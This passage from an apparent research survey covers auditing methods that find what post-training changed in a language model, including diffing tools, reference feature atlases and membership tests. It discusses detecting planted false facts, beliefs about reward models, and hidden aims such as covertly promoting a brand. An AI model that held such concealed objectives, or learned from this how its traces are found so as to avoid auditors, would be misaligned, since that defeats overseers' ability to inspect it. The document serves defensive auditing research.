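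Minder and colleagues tested the base model as the baseline, in place of the chat model, on five sets of false facts in Qwen3 1.7B and a small Llama 3.2 model. The agent's grades did not differ significantly between the two baselines, though with only ten models the test could have missed a modest drop. The token lists and the altered answers pointed to the false facts somewhat less strongly with the base model, but still clearly. This is still the most encouraging result for anyone who has to work with an imperfect baseline, because the agent found the answer even though the baseline lacked all of the chat training.

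This is probably because chat training hardly produces a readable average shift, although it changes a model a great deal. Minder and colleagues applied the lens to the base and chat versions of three models and found almost nothing related to chat training. The one apparent exception was seven Chinese phrases in Qwen3 1.7B, such as "on the basis of" and "under the condition", whose significance is unclear. The researchers didn't have the developers' training data, so they judged relevance using a general description of chat training and a public set of instructions. They could have missed traces specific to the real data.

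For an investigator who wants to know what post-training did, the roles are reversed, because the broad change is now what they need to find. The lens reveals little of that change even with the true base model as the baseline, and any errors in a reverted model can only make it harder to find.

The order of training also matters. In the experiment, the narrow training came last and dominated the difference vectors, but with a reverted baseline, the reversion comes last.

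Training on a specialised field falls between these extremes. Minder and colleagues examined three versions of a Qwen model that reads images, which other researchers had fine-tuned on medical, food and satellite pictures. The fine-tuning left almost no trace. Still, GPT-5 identified the field better from the lens output alone than from 50 prompts without the lens. The advantage disappeared when GPT-5 could also send five prompts, because it often mentioned the right answer at first and then got sidetracked into describing imaginary pictures to the models. Post-training for a particular skill, such as writing code, might leave a similarly faint but usable trace.

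The experiment can't show whether a reversion would remove the false facts, because a base model never learned them. Researchers could test this fairly easily by fine-tuning one of the false-fact models on web pages until it behaves like a base model. They could then compare the original and reverted models with the lens, and see how the agent's grade differs from its grade with the true base as the baseline. They could also test whether the reverted model retains the false facts, since the shift could disappear while the facts remain, or the reverse.

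### Diff Mining

The lens works on a middle layer, but Minder and colleagues found that the token lists became more informative towards the last layer. Diff Mining, which Kocher and colleagues published in August 2026, uses the final logits instead and ranks tokens by how much their logits increase.

Diff Mining can use changes that never show in a model's answers. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "cake" from one in a billion to one in a million at every position in ordinary text. The model will still almost never write the word there, but its logit has risen by about 6.9 relative to an unchanged token. Diff Mining counts the token at every position where this happens, so a small but consistent preference can reach the top of the list.

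Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on versions of Qwen3 1.7B trained on the false facts about cakes mixed with increasing amounts of web text. At every mixing ratio up to 1 to 2, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens, and an agent given its output earned better grades, including on the heavily diluted models where the lens had failed. But the comparison covers only one set of false facts in one small model. It also used only the logit-lens form of the Activation Difference Lens, which Minder and colleagues had found to work less well than Patchscope.

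Kocher and colleagues also tested Diff Mining on a much larger training run, in which DeepSeek had trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the written reasoning of its R1 model. The top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps" and "Alright". Anyone who read a few of the model's answers would notice that it often uses such words, but the result shows that broader training can leave a readable trace in the logits.

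In the hardest test, on the Llama 3.3 70B model with 52 planted beliefs about reward models, the list pointed to at least a third of the beliefs. The table shows part of the list. The third column gives the share of positions at which each token's increase was among the 100 largest.

| Rank | Token | Share of positions | What the model believes reward models prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI | 60.6% | (general theme of all the beliefs) |
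| 5 | Kotlin | 14.9% | Kotlin code without nullable types |
| 8 | chocolate | 12.5% | Recipes that contain chocolate |
| 11 | atomic | 11.5% | Chemical elements with their atomic numbers |
| 33 | for | 7.7% | (none) |
| 39 | Perl | 7.4% | Perl scripts with full syntax |
| 41 | poetry | 7.3% | Extra rhymes after a poem |
| 49 | on | 7.1% | (none) |

The researchers had the full list of beliefs when they matched tokens to beliefs. An auditor who saw only "atomic", "Aluminum" and "calcium" would probably guess that the model had learned something about chemistry, but would need further tests to find out what. The tokens also depended on the text used. School maths problems brought up "odds", which matches a belief about how to write probabilities, but ordinary web pages did not.

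### What greater sensitivity would do to a reverted baseline

When the baseline is a reverted model, an incomplete reversion doesn't affect the ranking of tokens if it undoes the same fraction of every logit change that post-training made. For example, if the reversion undoes exactly a tenth of every change, all the differences are a tenth of their proper size, but their order is the same, so Diff Mining produces the same list as it would with the true base.

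Real reversions are unlikely to be so even, and they add other changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that post-training raised the logit of "chocolate" by 2 and didn't affect programming terms. The reversion undoes a tenth of that increase, so the logit is 0.2 higher in the post-trained model than in the reverted one. If training on web pages also lowers the logits of programming terms by 0.3, all of them will rank above "chocolate" in the diff, and the investigator will conclude that post-training was mostly about code.

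The table above suggests that even a small artefact might hide the tokens that point to the beliefs. Even with an exact baseline, "Perl" and "poetry" ranked below "for", which is unrelated to any of the beliefs. An artefact that raised a few dozen unrelated tokens at one position in ten would push "Perl" and "poetry" well down the list. So a more sensitive method can recover more of what a partial reversion leaves in the diff, but it is just as sensitive to the reversion's artefacts.

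This list contains only increases, so some artefacts would not appear in it. If fine-tuning on web pages made vulgar words more likely in the reverted model, those words would have negative differences. They would appear at the other end of the ranking, where an investigator would look for what post-training had suppressed.

Another version of Diff Mining may help to separate artefacts from real effects. It uses non-negative matrix factorisation to group tokens whose logits rise in the same contexts. Kocher and colleagues tried it on a model that had learned false facts about both cakes and comments in computer code. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another mostly programming terms. A third consisted almost entirely of word fragments in capitals from the headings of the synthetic documents. Artefacts of a reversion might similarly form a separate group. The investigator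 would have a fair chance of recognising it by comparing it with the reversion texts, which are available, unlike the developer's post-training data.

A reverted baseline would cause a different problem for the modified crosscoder of Kassem and colleagues, which matched the lens on ten model organisms. After finding a feature that seems specific to the fine-tuned model, they add its direction to the baseline's activations as well. If the baseline then shows the new behaviour, it presumably already had the ability, and fine-tuning only made the model use it. The same result in a reverted model would be much weaker evidence that the ability existed before post-training, because the model could have acquired it in post-training and kept it through the reversion.

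### Using other models as the reference

An investigator without the base model could also compare the snapshot with models from other developers. These models contain no leftovers from the snapshot's post-training, but they differ from the snapshot in many other ways.

Kassem and colleagues describe a version of the crosscoder, by Jiralerspong and Bricken (2025), that compares models with different architectures and reserves part of its dictionary for features that belong to only one model. According to Kassem and colleagues, it isolates large and stable differences between independently trained models, whereas fine-tuning often makes subtle ones. These differences could also come from pretraining, so finding them doesn't show what post-training changed.

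In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) train one sparse dictionary of 65,536 features on the activations of four reference models, all assistants with 7 to 9 billion weights, and interpret those features once. To examine a new model, they run it and the references on the same text, keep the dictionary fixed, and learn only a linear map that predicts the new model's activations from the features active in the references. They then use a second sparse autoencoder to look for features in the residual, the part of the activations that the map can't reconstruct.

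They tested this on Mistral and Qwen assistants into which they had planted hidden aims, such as promoting an invented dessert brand or defending the ancient theory that planets move in epicycles. In all six runs, the planted feature ranked first in the residual. They also tried an ordinary sparse autoencoder and a two-model crosscoder on Mistral, but neither ranked the planted feature first.

However, the residual contains much more than the planted aim. The map left 59% of the variance in Mistral's activations and 73% in Qwen's unexplained, compared with 31 to 53% for the models Wu and Che trained the dictionaries on. Much of the variation in each new model's activations therefore counts as unusual, whether it comes from pretraining, post-training or the limits of a linear map.

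The Qwen model's residual also contained a group of features about emergency powers, suspended media and public order. Strengthening or weakening them changed how often the model refused political requests and how often it used law-and-order arguments. Wu and Che present this only as a difference between Qwen and the reference models. Their results don't show whether Alibaba's post-training or the pretraining text caused the difference.

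All the reference models were assistants, so traits that assistants share, such as a typical way of refusing, should be in the shared dictionary and not in the residual. This helps in finding an unusual hidden aim, but it hides most of what someone studying post-training in general would want to see. A dictionary trained on open base models might move these traits into the residual, but they would still be mixed with everything that distinguishes one developer's pretraining from another's.

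The last option is to use no reference model. Jun and No (2026), in *JUMP*, measured how much this hurts performance on a related task, telling whether a given document was part of a model's fine-tuning data. They studied two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream, which fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. They fine-tuned each model separately on 1,000 documents from each of six collections, then tried to distinguish these documents from 1,000 others of the same kind.

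When the earlier checkpoint is available, the test hides the tokens that the checkpoint predicts least well and measures how much more probability the fine-tuned model assigns to them than the checkpoint does. The checkpoint shows how predictable the document was before fine-tuning, so the test can distinguish a document used in fine-tuning from one that was already easy to predict. Without the checkpoint, the test compares the correct token with the fine-tuned model's own alternatives for the same position.

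| Model | AUC with the earlier checkpoint | AUC without it |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 0.902 | 0.609 |
| Dream | 0.942 | 0.638 |

The test without a checkpoint kept only 27 to 31% of the advantage over guessing. It also needs a candidate document, so it can confirm a suspicion about the training data but can't reveal a change that nobody has thought of.

A reverted model could take the checkpoint's place in this test and provide some measure of how predictable each document is, which the version without a checkpoint lacks. But it might also have retained some of what it learned from the fine-tuning documents, as the reversed models of Huang and colleagues apparently did with the safe answers. That would shrink the gap the test relies on, most of all for the documents the model retained best.
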